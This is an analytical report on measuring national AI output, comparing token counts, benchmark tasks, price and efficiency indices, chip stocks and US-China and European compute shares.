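| | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output tokens per second | 400 million | 100 million |
| Output tokens per run of the benchmark | 43 million | 5 million |
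| Runs of the benchmark per second | 9.3 | 20 |

A has four times B's token output but completes less than half as much work.

The ranking depends on the task, though. If both models can translate a paragraph in 500 tokens, A does 800,000 translations per second and B does 200,000. When the countries do both kinds of work, B stays ahead only if they do fewer than about 15,000 translations for each run of the benchmark. A national count of tasks therefore needs a fixed basket of tasks, like the basket of goods behind a consumer price index, and people can reasonably disagree about what goes in it.

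Historical data on tasks are also scarce. Zhu built series of prices per completed task, but had to apply token counts from a single round of measurements, made by Artificial Analysis in July or August 2026, to all earlier months. The results were too uncertain to establish that the quality-adjusted price of a task had fallen at all.

Another advantage of benchmark tasks is that a program can check the answers. In ordinary work a person has to check them, so a model that often fails wastes people's time as well as computing.

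### Weighting by price

Economists usually add up unlike goods by weighting each one by its price. By list price, one output token from GPT-5.5 would count as much as 7.5 from Kimi K2.6. But prices include profit. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about profit, a weight based on cost would be about half as large.

Prices are a loose guide to usefulness too. Reaching 27% on FrontierMath cost about a third as much with GPT-5.2 as with o4-mini. Since GPT-5.2 used 8.6 times fewer tokens, each of its tokens must have cost about 2.9 times as much. Weighting tokens by price would therefore capture only a third of GPT-5.2's real advantage per token on this task. Competition and subsidies also differ between countries, so analysts who use price weights should apply one price list to every country.

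Comparing output across years also requires a price index, because otherwise a price cut would look like a fall in output. Zhu calculated two kinds of index from 21,024 list prices. A matched-model index follows the price of each existing model from month to month. A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how price depends on capability, and tracks the price of a given capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by about 7% a year and the hedonic index by about 40% a year (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%).

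The gap arises because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, and a matched-model index does not count the improvement. Half of the hedonic decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the data. The hedonic index did not decline from January to July 2026.

### The falling cost of a fixed level of performance

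Other researchers track the cheapest model that can reach a given score, and they find that costs fall much faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games that the cost of reaching a fixed score falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In their most striking example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam of PhD-level science questions, fell 725-fold in less than 18 months, from 30 cents per question in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna.

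| Estimate | What became cheaper | Fall per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu, matched-model | The same model, per token | 1.07-fold |
| Zhu, hedonic | A given capability, per token, across models on sale | 1.7-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a benchmark at a given score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given score, per question | 13-fold |
| Epoch AI, earlier analysis | Tokens from models that reach a given score | 9- to 900-fold |

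*The Price of Progress* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers leading models on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI compared several levels of performance on six benchmarks and found the widest range of price falls, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls were all recent, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

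The estimates disagree partly because they track different things. The price of the cheapest model at a given score can fall very quickly even if most customers keep paying more for other models, and the cost per question also falls when newer models use fewer tokens. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. An estimate based on recent milestones will therefore be much higher than one based on old ones. The rate also varies by subject, from 7–10-fold a year for games to 16–19-fold for mathematics.

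Any national series based on spending would depend mostly on which price estimate is used. If a country's spending on AI services tripled in a year, its output at constant quality would have grown 3.2-fold by Zhu's matched-model index, 5-fold by the hedonic index and 39-fold by Roodman and Bye's rate. The hedonic index seems the best of the three because it covers the whole range of models. The 39-fold figure would be right only if everybody always switched to the cheapest adequate model.

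None of these price falls comes only from a gain in capacity. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so some of the fall may be a subsidy to users. *The Price of Progress* attributes the decline to a mixture of economic forces, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. Hardware probably explains a small part of the decline. AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a factor of nearly 9 for better models, better software and lower profits.

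### Intelligence per watt from 2023 to 2025

Profits and subsidies don't distort measurements of power. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used their efficiency metric, which feeds into Gross Domestic Intelligence, to track progress over two years. They assembled about a million queries: 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 reasoning questions and 38,500 questions from two tests of expert knowledge. None of the queries had a follow-up.

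For questions with a known answer, a model's response counted as accurate if it matched. For chat prompts, another language model compared the response with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, and a win or a tie counted as accurate. The researchers measured power by reading the chips' own sensors every 50 milliseconds while the system handled one query at a time. These readings cover only the AI chip (on Apple's hardware, only the graphics part of it), and such software readings can be off by 10–15%.

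They then compared the best small model and best local chip of each year. The last row of the table is accuracy divided by accuracy per watt.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Chip | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Accuracy | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.00079 | 0.00180 | 0.00418 |
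| Implied power | 293 W | 271 W | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to models and 1.7 to chips. The 3.1 is the rise in accuracy, from 23.2% to 71.3%, and the 1.7 matches the fall in power, from 293 to 171 watts. The calculation does not count the increase in chip speed.

Counting energy instead of power changes the gain to 18-fold. Models still contribute a factor of 3.1, but chips now contribute more than models, with a factor of 5.9. If both calculations cover the same systems, queries must have finished about 3.4 times as fast. The 18-fold gain is the relevant one for a country with a fixed supply of electricity.

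The split is imprecise because a model that uses fewer weights per token also makes a chip seem faster. The starting accuracy may also have been unusually low. The 2023 model appears under the name of its base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions. If the researchers used that version, some of the jump in accuracy comes from comparing it with models that had this training. All three systems are machines for individual users, so the gains may not carry over to data centres that serve hundreds of people at once.

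### Linking, retirement and revision

A measure that works for one year can fail when used to compare different years. Kimi K2.6 was a sensible reference model in May 2026, but in a few years hardly anyone will run it, and chip makers will design for very different models. A fixed capability threshold also becomes less useful over time. The most capable models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, so a threshold of 150, which only the best models could reach in August 2025, will soon exclude very little.

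Statisticians face the same problem when shoppers stop buying an old product. They price the old and new products side by side for a period, then link the two series. The same method works for reference models, as these invented figures show:

| Year | Tokens per second, old model | Tokens per second, new model | Linked index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 billion | | 100 |
| 2 | 20 billion | 8 billion | 333 |
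| 3 | | 28 billion | 1,167 |

Capacity grew 3.5-fold between years 2 and 3, from 8 to 28 billion. Comparing the 28 billion directly with the 20 billion would show growth of only 40%. Zhu's hedonic index uses a more elaborate version of this method, which runs a regression over a moving window of months and splices each new window to the earlier results where they overlap.

Linking preserves each country's growth rate, but the gap between two countries can still differ between the old and new models. If the new model suits one country's chips much better, that country's lead will jump in the year of the switch. Publishing results from both models for the overlapping year would show how much of the change comes from switching models.

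Analysts also have to remove old chips from the stock. Epoch AI doesn't do this in its series on computing capacity, arguing that the effect is negligible because the stock grows much faster than it wears out. That is right for the world as a whole, where the stock grows 3.3-fold a year and chips more than four years old make up less than 1% of it. In a country whose stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, they would make up about 20%, and failing to remove them could be a serious error. Some chips also drop out of the measure while they still work, because the new reference model is too large to run on them.

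Epoch AI refits the whole ECI whenever it adds results, so a model's score can change even if the model hasn't been retested. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 also moved by about 1 point on average when Epoch AI adopted a new statistical method in November 2026. At 14 points a year, that equals almost four weeks of progress, enough to move a model across a threshold.

Epoch AI's January 2026 table of chip sales lists 541,000 B300s sold in the third quarter of 2025 and 180,000 in the fourth. The fourth-quarter figure is lower because it covers less than a month. Nvidia's financial quarter ended on 26 October, and Epoch AI marks the figure as incomplete. Anyone who builds a national series from such data should save each dated version and recalculate all the years together, so that a revision doesn't look like growth.

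### Why published growth rates differ

Epoch AI's researchers have published several growth rates that seem to describe the same thing:

| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stock of AI computing power | 3.3× (90% interval 2.7–4.1×) | Since 2022 |
| Computing power added each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Modelled supply of Kimi K2.6 tokens | 3.4× | Projection from longer trends |
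| Capacity for agent work | 4.6× | One recent year |
| 8-bit arithmetic capacity | 2.6× | The same year |

The 3.3× and 2.5× trends differ mainly because they start at different dates, rather than because one measures total capacity and the other measures additions to it. Epoch AI presents the 3.3× as growth in total capacity, but calculated it by fitting a trend to quarterly sales since 2022. That period includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s. The 2.5× trend starts after that surge.

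A stock of computing power can grow faster than the annual additions to it for some years after a surge in additions. Suppose companies add 1 unit in 2022, 6 in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 37.5 in 2025, so that additions grow 2.5-fold a year from 2024. The stock grows 3.1-fold in 2024, from 7 units to 22, and 2.7-fold in 2025, to 59.5. Its growth rate gets closer to 2.5-fold every year. The 2.6-fold growth that Li found for 8-bit arithmetic fits this pattern.

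Epoch AI's assumptions make modelled token supply follow the longer trend in arithmetic almost automatically, so its 3.4× growth isn't independent evidence that token capacity is growing at that rate.

Li's 4.6× is based on the Inference Performance Index. Dividing it by 2.6 shows that each unit of arithmetic speed in the stock supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Much of this gain probably comes from the move from eight-chip servers to racks of 72 chips with far more memory. It may not recur every year, because it depends on how quickly buyers adopt a new design.

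Output is erratic over short periods. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* records that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of chips rose by about 65%. The rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips.

Small differences between these rates become large when projected over several years. Over three years, growth of 2.5-fold a year multiplies capacity by 16, 3.3-fold by 36 and 4.6-fold by 97. For the near future, growth of 2.5- to 2.7-fold a year seems the best guide to arithmetic capacity. Capacity for agents will probably grow faster, but a single year of data is a weak basis for estimating how much faster.

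All five rates leave out improvements in the models, so output at a fixed quality grows faster than any of them. The rates are also global, and a country that can buy plenty of arithmetic speed but not the newest racks would miss much of the difference between 2.6 and 4.6.

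## The United States and China measured in different ways

China is in roughly that position, because American export controls stop it from buying Nvidia's newest racks. The United States is 7 to 10 times ahead on most hardware measures, but China is level or ahead on token counts.

The hardware ratios come mainly from two organisations. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page gives each country's share of the world's AI computing power. *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, compares what each country uses. One of the token ratios comes from Azhar and Petrovic (2026), who describe visits to 14 Chinese AI and robotics labs. Huxiu (虎嗅) republished their account in Chinese.

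| Measure | United States to China | Date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of AI chips, by location | at most 4.6 to 1 | since 2022 | 何, from Epoch AI's data |
| Computing power, by location | 7 to 1 | since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power used | 8 to 1 | 2026 | IFP |
| Computing power of the five largest developers on each side | 10 to 1 | 2026 | IFP |
| Electricity for AI chips | about 4 to 1 | 2026 | derived from Epoch AI's figures |
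| AI revenue, OpenAI against ByteDance | about 10 to 1 | 2026 | 虎嗅 |
| Tokens served, outside estimate | less than 1 to 2 | February 2026 | Azhar and Petrovic |
| Tokens served, published counts | about 1 to 1 | March to May 2026 | Chinese government, Google, OpenAI |

Some of these figures are rough. 何 gives China's share of the world's chips as 18% but doesn't give the American share. The United States can have at most the remaining 82%, so the ratio of 4.6 is an upper limit. The revenue row compares one company from each country. The last row compares China's official count for March with a US figure that covers Google's products and OpenAI's API but leaves out ChatGPT, Anthropic and all other American providers.

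The electricity ratio is the 7 to 1 computing ratio adjusted for efficiency. OpenAI's chips provided about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the end of 2025, while two large Chinese sites studied by Epoch AI provide about 480 and 560. China therefore needs more power for the same amount of computing, so the gap in electricity is smaller than the gap in computing. In *The Weakest Link*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation agrees that the United States leads in data-centre power, but thinks China's energy base and central planning may put it in a better position to expand.

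### Computing power by location

The 7 to 1 ratio comes from Epoch AI's shares of computing power since 2022, which are 72% for the United States and about 10% for China. The American share is rising and was 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026.

Other recent estimates are close. Dan Wang writes in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026) that the United States has roughly seven times China's capacity. Azhar and Petrovic put the ratio at eight, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine. Some of these estimates probably share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

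Ratios for new production are far higher. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an IFP estimate that the United States will produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents of computing power in 2026 and Huawei 62,000 to 160,000, a ratio of between 43 and 111 to 1. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. These figures measure chip production, so they exclude all the chips China imported and include chips that US companies sell abroad in the US total.

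According to an older IFP estimate, the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China if Washington banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any. Approving Nvidia's B30A for export would greatly shrink that lead.

China's own statistics provide a partial check. The research firm Trivium China (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia has 277 exaFLOP/s of AI computing, about 17% of the national total, and that this is roughly the size of SpaceX's Colossus 1 campus. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 280,000 H100-equivalents, so one exaFLOP/s in the official figures seems to equal about 1,000 H100s, which matches the H100's 16-bit speed. At that rate, the industry ministry's figure of 2,185 exaFLOP/s for June 2026 would be about 2.2 million H100-equivalents.

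Epoch AI's figures give China ten per cent of the roughly 44 million H100-equivalents in the world by July, or 4.4 million, which is twice the official count. The official count may omit private or smuggled hardware, and Epoch AI's includes chips that nobody has installed yet. Using the official count for China and Epoch AI's for the United States would double the American lead to 14 to 1, so both figures should come from the same source.

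### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They bought high-resolution satellite images and used the cooling equipment visible in them to work out which buildings held AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They excluded the north zone because it has very few cooling towers, while AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power as ordinary ones in the same space and so need far more cooling. The four finished buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

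They then looked for signs that the buildings were in use, such as water vapour above the cooling towers and the coloured ghost images that turning fans leave in satellite pictures. Three of the four were running by August 2026.

The images don't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the mix of chips it had been selling four months earlier. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger therefore has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, with a range of about 3% to 12%.

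One assumption in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) is that the racks are about 76% full, which is the reported occupancy rate for the whole surrounding district. Huawei may well fill its AI buildings more completely. If they were full, the campus would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents, still less than a tenth of Colossus 2's total.

China also has a larger site than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly ByteDance's, with about 123,000 H100-equivalents. Comparing the largest known site in each country therefore gives a ratio of about 9 to 1 instead of 14 to 1.

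Either ratio is more informative about training than about output, because inference can run at many smaller sites. For measuring output, the study is mainly useful as a physical check on Huawei's chips. It suggests that about 11% of the 910Cs Huawei had sold were at this campus, which is plausible for a flagship site.

### From owners to users

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database tracks who owns the world's chips, but most leading developers don't own the ones they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how it estimates use for five American developers. The evidence is different for each:

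| Developer | Main evidence | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Its own disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | An estimated share of Google's chips | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.4 gigawatts, from an OpenAI memo to investors | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | An estimated share of Meta's chips | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
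| SpaceXAI | The size of the two Colossus campuses | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's chip count from power, using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time, and gets 1.74 million H100-equivalents. It checks this independently against OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, which was reportedly $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the spending rate at the end of the year by rental prices gives a very close figure of 1.64 million.

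The DeepMind estimate is much softer. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch AI thinks 69% were installed and running. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning computing serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, so 46% overall:

> 4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 = 1.58 million

Epoch AI openly describes these shares as guesswork. It also counts chips that are available to a developer, without estimating how busy they are.

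A company can use far more or far fewer chips than it owns. OpenAI owns almost none of the chips it uses, while DeepMind uses less than a third of what Google owns. But most of the rentals behind these gaps are between American companies, and only rentals that cross a border affect the national ratio. When Anthropic rents Colossus 1 from SpaceX, for example, the American total doesn't change.

The five developers together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as all of China. If IFP's ratio of 10 to 1 held at the same date, China's five largest developers would have had about 600,000 in total. With a total that small, one company's foreign rentals could change the ratio substantially. If ByteDance rented 200,000 of those H100-equivalents outside China, leaving them out would raise the ratio from 10 to 1 to about 15 to 1.

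### Rented chips and exported tokens

Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* report notes that Chinese companies renting chips abroad face limits on what they do with the chips and checks against sanctions lists. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the most they could rent, starting with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't sell cloud services leaves 16 million, and subtracting the computing reserved for American frontier labs leaves about 9 million available for commercial rental. Chinese customers' actual rentals must be far lower because everyone else uses the same market.

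The following example shows how rentals would change the national ratio. It uses Epoch AI's shares and a world total of 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but the assumptions about foreign use are invented.

| Basis | United States | China | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | 15.8 million | 2.2 million | 7.2 |
| Use, if Americans use half the chips in third countries | 17.8 million | 2.2 million | 8.1 |
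| The same, if Chinese companies also rent 1 million there | 17.8 million | 3.2 million | 5.6 |

Counting by use can therefore move the ratio in either direction. The United States leads China by about 8 to 1 in ownership, even if only the five largest American owners, which hold 71% of the world's total, are counted. China is not close to parity on any of the three measures, but a million rented H100-equivalents would matter far more to China than to the United States.

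Tokens also cross borders. MiniMax earns more than 70% of its revenue outside China, according to Azhar and Petrovic, so a count based on where tokens are used would probably credit much of its output to other countries. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that America's strength in chips and cloud services helps Chinese models spread.

### Why token counts point the other way

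Azhar and Petrovic estimate that China used 9 quadrillion tokens in February 2026, more than twice as many as the main Western suppliers. Azhar also runs Exponential View, the newsletter behind the world estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter. The two estimates are consistent, since 9 quadrillion a month for China plus half as much for the Western suppliers comes to about 40 quadrillion a quarter. But they probably come from the same work, so they shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence.

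The February estimate is about 320 trillion tokens a day, but China's official count was only 140 trillion in March. The estimate fits much better with the 500 trillion reported for June, which is some further evidence that the June figure has a broader scope than the March one.

But if the outside estimate is right, China is generating twice as many tokens as the United States with an eighth of the computing power. It would then be using about a sixteenth as much computing per token, assuming both countries devote similar shares of their chips to serving users. Prices suggest that such a large difference is possible. Azhar and Petrovic report that DeepSeek V4 Pro costs between an eleventh and a twenty-eighth as much to use as comparable Anthropic models. They also report that leading Chinese developers have gross margins of 50–70%, so subsidies probably don't explain most of the price gap.

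Part of it comes from engineering. DeepSeek's compressed attention cuts the KV cache by 93%, and its smaller V4 Flash model needs about a tenth as much memory for inference as the previous generation. Other Chinese labs adopted compressed attention within about a year. Low prices then encourage people to use more tokens, including for tasks nobody would pay Anthropic's prices for.

The rest of the gap may come more from how the counts were made than from efficiency. "Main Western suppliers" is a narrower group than a whole country, and the two counts may treat cached input differently. A twofold difference between such counts is too small to establish which country produces more text.

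### What supports each reading

The best argument for the American lead is that the United States can run the same efficient models. The weights of DeepSeek and Kimi are public, so an American operator with eight times the computing power could serve them on its own chips and keep most of its hardware advantage. Chinese operators can't copy Nvidia's newest racks in the same way. Parrack adds that computing power becomes more valuable as models improve, because each extra chip can run more AI researchers or AI workers in the economy.

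Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its computing while American companies keep theirs separate. This objection is serious for training, because all the chips in China at the end of 2025 came to about 2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI had. It matters much less for national output, which already adds up what separate companies can produce.

The Chinese case is that efficiency and adoption determine how much useful work gets done. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese policymakers as more interested in efficient models and in using AI throughout the economy than in a race to the most powerful system. If most useful work is easy, a cheap model's answer is worth as much as an expensive one's, and it would be a mistake to count it for less. Some of the work is also done on people's own computers, which no token count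 includes. People have downloaded a small version of DeepSeek-R1 85 million times from Ollama, a service for running models locally.

Azhar and Petrovic go further and estimate that Chinese labs get 4 to 7 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing as standard scaling laws predict. Dividing an 8-to-1 lead by that would reduce it to between 1.1 and 2 to 1. I don't think the division works as a measure of output. The estimate compares how good the models are with the computing available to train them, so it has little bearing on how much computing it takes to serve them. Rented or smuggled chips that the estimate missed would also look like efficiency, as would any training on the answers of American models.

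It is reasonable to think that China leads in present use of AI, although the counts are too inconsistent to establish this. The case that the United States leads in capacity is much stronger.

### Ratios at equal quality

Comparing the two countries' output at equal quality has to start from hardware and assume that both run the same model. Token counts mix models of different ability, and revenue values each country's output at its own prices. A chip count gives an H20 the same weight as a GB300. Computing power by location or use is the best starting point, but the ratio between the countries still depends on the workload.

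If arithmetic limits the work, the American lead is about 7 to 1. If memory bandwidth limits it, the lead is smaller, because China's 1.5 million H20s have a combined bandwidth of about 6 million terabytes per second. China's other chips add another 6 million if they have as much bandwidth per unit of arithmetic as an H100. China would then have about 17% of the world's 70 million terabytes per second. The American lead would be about 4 to 1, assuming the United States has 80% of the bandwidth outside China, as it does for computing power.

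For agents using very large models, the United States' lead is probably above 10 to 1. If 72% of the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 are in the United States, and a GB200 counts for 0.8 of a GB300, the American racks come to about 2.2 million GB300-equivalents. At the H100's rating on Li's index, China's whole stock would come to about 130,000, or perhaps 180,000 if half of the smuggled computing power is in Nvidia's B200s. The estimate is weakest for Huawei's hardware, because Horinger has "hypernode" servers designed for large models, and the fast connections between their chips could give them a much higher rating than the H100's.

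| Same model on both sides, work limited by | United States to China |
| --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | about 7 to 1 |
| Memory bandwidth | about 4 to 1 |
| Memory and connections between chips, for agents | probably above 10 to 1 |

These ratios assume that Chinese chips run as efficiently as Nvidia's and that both countries use the same share of their hardware for inference. The second assumption seems roughly right, since more than half of China's computing serves users, according to Azhar and Petrovic, compared with about half of OpenAI's in 2025. Even on bandwidth-limited work, China would need to devote about four times as large a share of its hardware to serving users as the United States does to match American output.

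The ratios also apply only to models that both countries can run. Wang estimates that the leading American labs are six to nine months ahead, which is about 7 to 10 points on Epoch AI's capability index at the recent rate of progress. If only the newest American models meet the quality threshold, output from Chinese models counts as zero, however many chips China has.

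## National measures in rankings, policy and forecasts

Most comparisons that cover dozens of countries combine many indicators of AI activity into a single score, and computing power is usually a small part of it. They don't estimate output, or even count AI chips.

### How composite indices work

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool scores 36 countries on 42 indicators. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, group these into eight pillars, such as research, economy, education and infrastructure. They first rescale each indicator so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 100:

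> Score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The Stanford team then takes a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar, and a weighted average of the pillars. Four senior members each chose weights from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median. The team gave some pillars it considered important a low weight because their data were patchy. If a country has no figure for an indicator, it gets the median of all the countries.

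Only two of the 42 indicators measure computing power: a country's number of supercomputers and their total speed. Both come from the Top500 list, which leaves out most commercial AI hardware. China has also stopped declaring new machines to the list, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024*. The tool's weights are not equal, but as a rough guide, if every pillar and every indicator within it had equal weight, the two indicators would make up about 6% of the total score. A country that went from no supercomputers to the world's largest stock would then gain about six points, less than the nine-point gap between Britain in third place and Singapore in tenth.

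Scores are also relative. If a country doubles its computing power while the leader triples its own, the country's score falls.

### Why China's rank varies

*The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a note for the US Federal Reserve, compares four indices. China ranks second on one and thirtieth on another. The last column below shows China's score divided by the US score.

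| Index | Subject | Countries | China's rank | China's score, US = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford | AI activity | 36 | 2 | 57 |
| World Intellectual Property Organization | Innovation in general | 133 | 11 | 90 |
| Oxford Insights | Governments' readiness to use AI | 188 | 23 | 83 |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Readiness to adopt AI | 174 | 30 | 83 |

China ranks highest on Stanford's index, where its score is also furthest behind that of the United States. The United States has 70 points, China 40 and Britain 27, so China is second by a wide margin. On the IMF's index, many rich countries have similar scores, and China is 30th despite being only 0.09 points behind Japan in 12th place.

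Much of the remaining difference between the rankings comes from what each index measures. Stanford mostly adds up national totals of papers, patents and investment, which favours large countries. In its per-person version, Luxembourg comes first and the United States third, and China isn't among the nine countries that Fattorini and colleagues single out for high scores. Readiness for AI, which some indices measure, depends much less on a country's size. The dates of the data also differ. Haag labels the Stanford scores as 2025, but they are identical to the ones Stanford published for 2023.

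None of the four indices shows an American lead close to the one in computing power, which is about 7 to 1. Haag calls computing power the clearest measure of a country's ability to develop and deploy AI, but good proxies for it are hard to find. In Haag's data, the American lead over China is 1.6 to 1 in installed servers, 5 to 1 in the capacity of known AI supercomputers and 12 to 1 in the number of data centres.

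The Tony Blair Institute's index of access to computing covers 67 countries, but it combines hardware with conditions that might help a country get more, such as energy independence and demand for AI skills. The index also illustrates a problem with counting servers. Switzerland, Ireland, the Netherlands and Canada have been replacing large numbers of inefficient servers with fewer machines designed for AI, so their server counts could fall while their AI capacity rises.

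*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) leaves computing power out of its scores. It lists documented facilities in each country, but doesn't present the lists as national totals because companies rarely disclose all their hardware or how fully they use it. For an index about policy, at least, this seems better than including an unreliable estimate in the scores.

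### The ranking that put the Emirates second

TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranks countries by computing power, using 746 clusters from Epoch AI's catalogue. Some of its results are strange. The last column is the third divided by the fourth.

| Country | Clusters | H100-equivalents | Megawatts | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 187 | 39.7 million | 19,800 | 2,000 |
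| United Arab Emirates | 8 | 23.1 million | 6,400 | 3,600 |
| Saudi Arabia | 9 | 7.2 million | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| South Korea | 13 | 5.1 million | 3,000 | 1,700 |
| China | 230 | 400,000 | 289 | 1,400 |

The figure for the Emirates is larger than the world's total stock at the end of 2025, which was about 22 million H100-equivalents. The figures for the top ten countries add up to 79 million.

The ranking almost certainly includes planned sites, although TRG Datacenters doesn't say so in its summary. It lists only 188,000 chips for the Emirates, so each would have to equal 123 H100s to match the country's listed computing power, but a GB300 has only about 2.5 times an H100's 8-bit speed. The chip count is probably so low because plans often state a site's power but not its number of chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, lists announcements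 of 5 gigawatts in the Emirates and 3 in South Korea. South Korea had no major AI data centre known to be operating in June 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

China's figure of 400,000 H100-equivalents, by contrast, is only about a fifth of what the country had at the end of 2025, because Chinese companies disclose so little. They also seldom announce detailed plans, so including planned sites hardly changes China's total but greatly raises those of the Gulf states. China had 14% of the capacity when Haag used only Epoch AI's records of existing clusters, but it has 0.5% of the top ten's total in TRG Datacenters' ranking. The ranking therefore compares the Emirates' planned capacity with a small part of China's existing capacity.

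### Europe's target of 15%

On 30 November 2026, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the European Union's special envoy for industrial AI, presented a blueprint with ten initiatives. One is to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026) puts the current share at under 5%. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the Commission would review the recommendations and back them with action.

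Even the starting point, the EU's current share of the world's AI computing power, is uncertain. Haag puts it at 4.8%, but that figure comes from a catalogue that covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than Amazon's campus in Indiana. The million Trainium2s there are equivalent to about 670,000 H100s, or 1.5% of the world total in July 2026. Either most of Europe's AI chips are in smaller or unreported sites, or its share is well below 5%.

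To know whether Europe has met the target, someone would have to settle several questions:

- **Which countries count.** In Europe 2031's forecast, Norway has 9% of Europe's capacity in 2031. Norway isn't in the EU, and neither is Britain. If Europe as a whole had 15% of the world's capacity, the EU would have less than 14%.
- **Whose chips count.** Europe 2031 also models a 15% share, and expects part of it to come from American companies building in Europe. Those data centres would count by location but not by ownership.
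- **What state the chips are in.** TRG Datacenters' ranking shows how much difference announced sites can make.
- **What the unit is.** Gigawatts, H100-equivalents and tokens per second can all give different shares.

Uncertainty about China's computing power has only a small effect on estimates of Europe's share. The official Chinese count is about half of Epoch AI's estimate, but using it instead would only raise a European share of 15% to 15.8%.

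A 15% share of the hardware wouldn't necessarily give Europe 15% of the world's output capacity. Suppose the rest of the world uses 60% of its chips to serve users. If Europe used 40% of its chips this way, it would have 10.5% of the world's output capacity, assuming the same chips and models. If it used 80%, it would have 19%. Europe's share may be closer to the higher figure, because few European companies train very large models.

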